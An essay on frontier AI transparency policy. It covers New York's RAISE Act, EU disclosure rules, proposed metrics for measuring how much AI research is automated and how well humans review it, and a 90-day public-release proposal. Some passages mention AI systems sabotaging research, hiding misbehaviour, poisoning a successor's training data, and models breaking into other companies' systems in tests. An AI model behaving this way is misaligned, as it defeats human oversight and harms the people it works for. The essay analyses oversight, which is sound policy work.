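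New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The two laws now have identical requirements for frameworks and pre-release reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The reports must include the results of the developer's risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

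The biggest difference may be who enforces the law. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as having broad powers to make and enforce rules. The office could therefore ask for better information as companies change how they work. Federal law might override both states' laws, though Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wants any federal bill mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

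The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure about training. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on, but it describes collections and websites, so an author can't look up an individual novel in it. Providers must also document where their data came from, how they prepared it and how much computing they used, and show this to the EU's AI Office on request. These records would let someone tell whether a model improved because of better methods or more hardware, but most of the information isn't public. Providers of the models classified as most risky must also report serious incidents to the AI Office.

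Chan and colleagues note that many leading companies stopped publishing their pretraining compute in 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard that began at Stanford, also shows a decline in disclosure. The average company scored about 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, because the index had added new questions and new companies. IBM still scored 95, which suggests that other companies could disclose much of what they withhold.

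### Measuring who does the research

Even full disclosure of data and compute wouldn't show how much of the work AI agents do, or whether people can still check it. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for this in March 2026. Some measure how far automation has gone, while others compare how much checking the research needs with how much it gets. These five are the most relevant to control:

| What a company would report | What it would help to show | Main weakness |
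|---|---|---|
| Computing used by agents inside the company, compared with customers' use | How much research AI is doing | Customer demand can also change the ratio |
| Hours that researchers spend on each activity | Whether anyone has time to review AI's work | An hour of review can be careful or careless |
| Defects in AI-written code and analyses, grouped by how closely people reviewed them | Whether review catches mistakes | Some defects surface late or never |
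| Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | How much supervision the systems need | A system may avoid detection |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | Where a person can still stop something | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without looking |

The third comes closest to measuring control, but it needs careful interpretation. Suppose a company finds defects in 2% of the changes that engineers read line by line and in 2% of those that nobody read. The review may be useless, or engineers may have chosen to read the riskiest changes and brought a much higher defect rate down to 2%. Randomly assigning some changes to line-by-line review would show which is true.

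The metrics are also more useful together. If AI takes a larger part in important decisions while defects in its work become more common, that is a stronger warning than either change alone. But most of the metrics describe automation that has already happened, and they can stay nearly flat during a sudden acceleration if AI takes over the last task that had been slowing everything else down.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some figures of this kind, such as the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads (26%) and how long OpenAI's agents run. These figures mostly measure how much work is automated. The companies have also described some serious incidents, but the public still has much less information about how often review fails.

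Outsiders have tried to estimate for themselves how AI providers divide their computing. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked investor letter from the fund Situational Awareness. In the letter, the fund estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude usage, up from under 10% in the first half of the year. That means Anthropic's own use rose at least 4.5-fold relative to its customers' use. If the estimate is right, it is a strong sign of automation, but it comes from an investor, not from Anthropic's accounts.

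A company could also misreport its metrics. It might understate automation to avoid government intervention, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, or overstate it to impress investors. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent groups collect some of the data, and that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps combined into industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets and help governments follow the general trend, but they would also hide a single company whose staff had lost track of what its agents were doing.

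Alan Chan, the paper's lead author, put it more bluntly at a briefing in September, saying "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026). He argued that companies' published tests may not match how they use their models, and that they have sometimes run models internally without the safeguards on the public versions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that those safeguards were missing in the tests where their models broke into other companies' systems.

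### Ninety days in public

A different kind of rule would make companies give the public access to the model itself. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law that included audits, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. The speed limit would make a company wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop a more capable one. On December 2, Patel proposed an amendment requiring the model to be available to the public for at least 90 days before the company could use it this way.

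The rule would fix some of the problems outsiders now have in measuring progress. They could test any model before it started work on its successor, so a long delay before release would no longer hide the models doing the research. They would also see far more behaviour than any test produces. If people sent the model ten million requests a day, a fault affecting one request in a million would occur about 900 times in 90 days.

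Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use in building the next one. If a company's monitors can't catch a user getting help with a bioweapon, he doubts they could catch agents poisoning the next model's training data. This is a good challenge to companies that keep their riskiest models for themselves. But public safeguards have to withstand strangers who keep trying new tricks, while a company can choose which employees use a model, so it could have a sound reason to trust its staff with a model it wouldn't sell.

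Three months of public use without incident wouldn't show that a model is safe to use for AI research, because customers mostly ask for other things. AdamYedidia, who otherwise finds the proposal very convincing, also has doubts on this point. Patel even says it might be sensible for the public version to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use it for that during the waiting period. If it did, 900 million requests would contain almost no evidence about the work that matters most. He would also accept releasing a version with stronger safeguards, such as Fable, instead of the internal version, Mythos. Outsiders would then be testing the safeguards as much as the model.

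A waiting period might not slow research much either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put Amodei's version into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, superintelligence arrived about four months later with a 60-day wait, and 37 days later with the 14-day wait Anthropic has voluntarily adopted. The delay was short because researchers kept working with the best model they were already allowed to use, which was only slightly behind the newest one. Patel's version would probably take companies more time, since preparing a public launch takes work, but its effect would also be limited because researchers could keep using the best model already allowed.

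The proposal is still worthwhile for the behaviour it would expose, but it would reveal almost nothing to the public about training data, rejected candidates or who approved the code. Users also couldn't tell whether a company was complying. If a provider secretly let an unreleased model write its successor's training code, the successor's answers might look normal. Someone would need the company's computing logs, or a position inside the company, to detect it.
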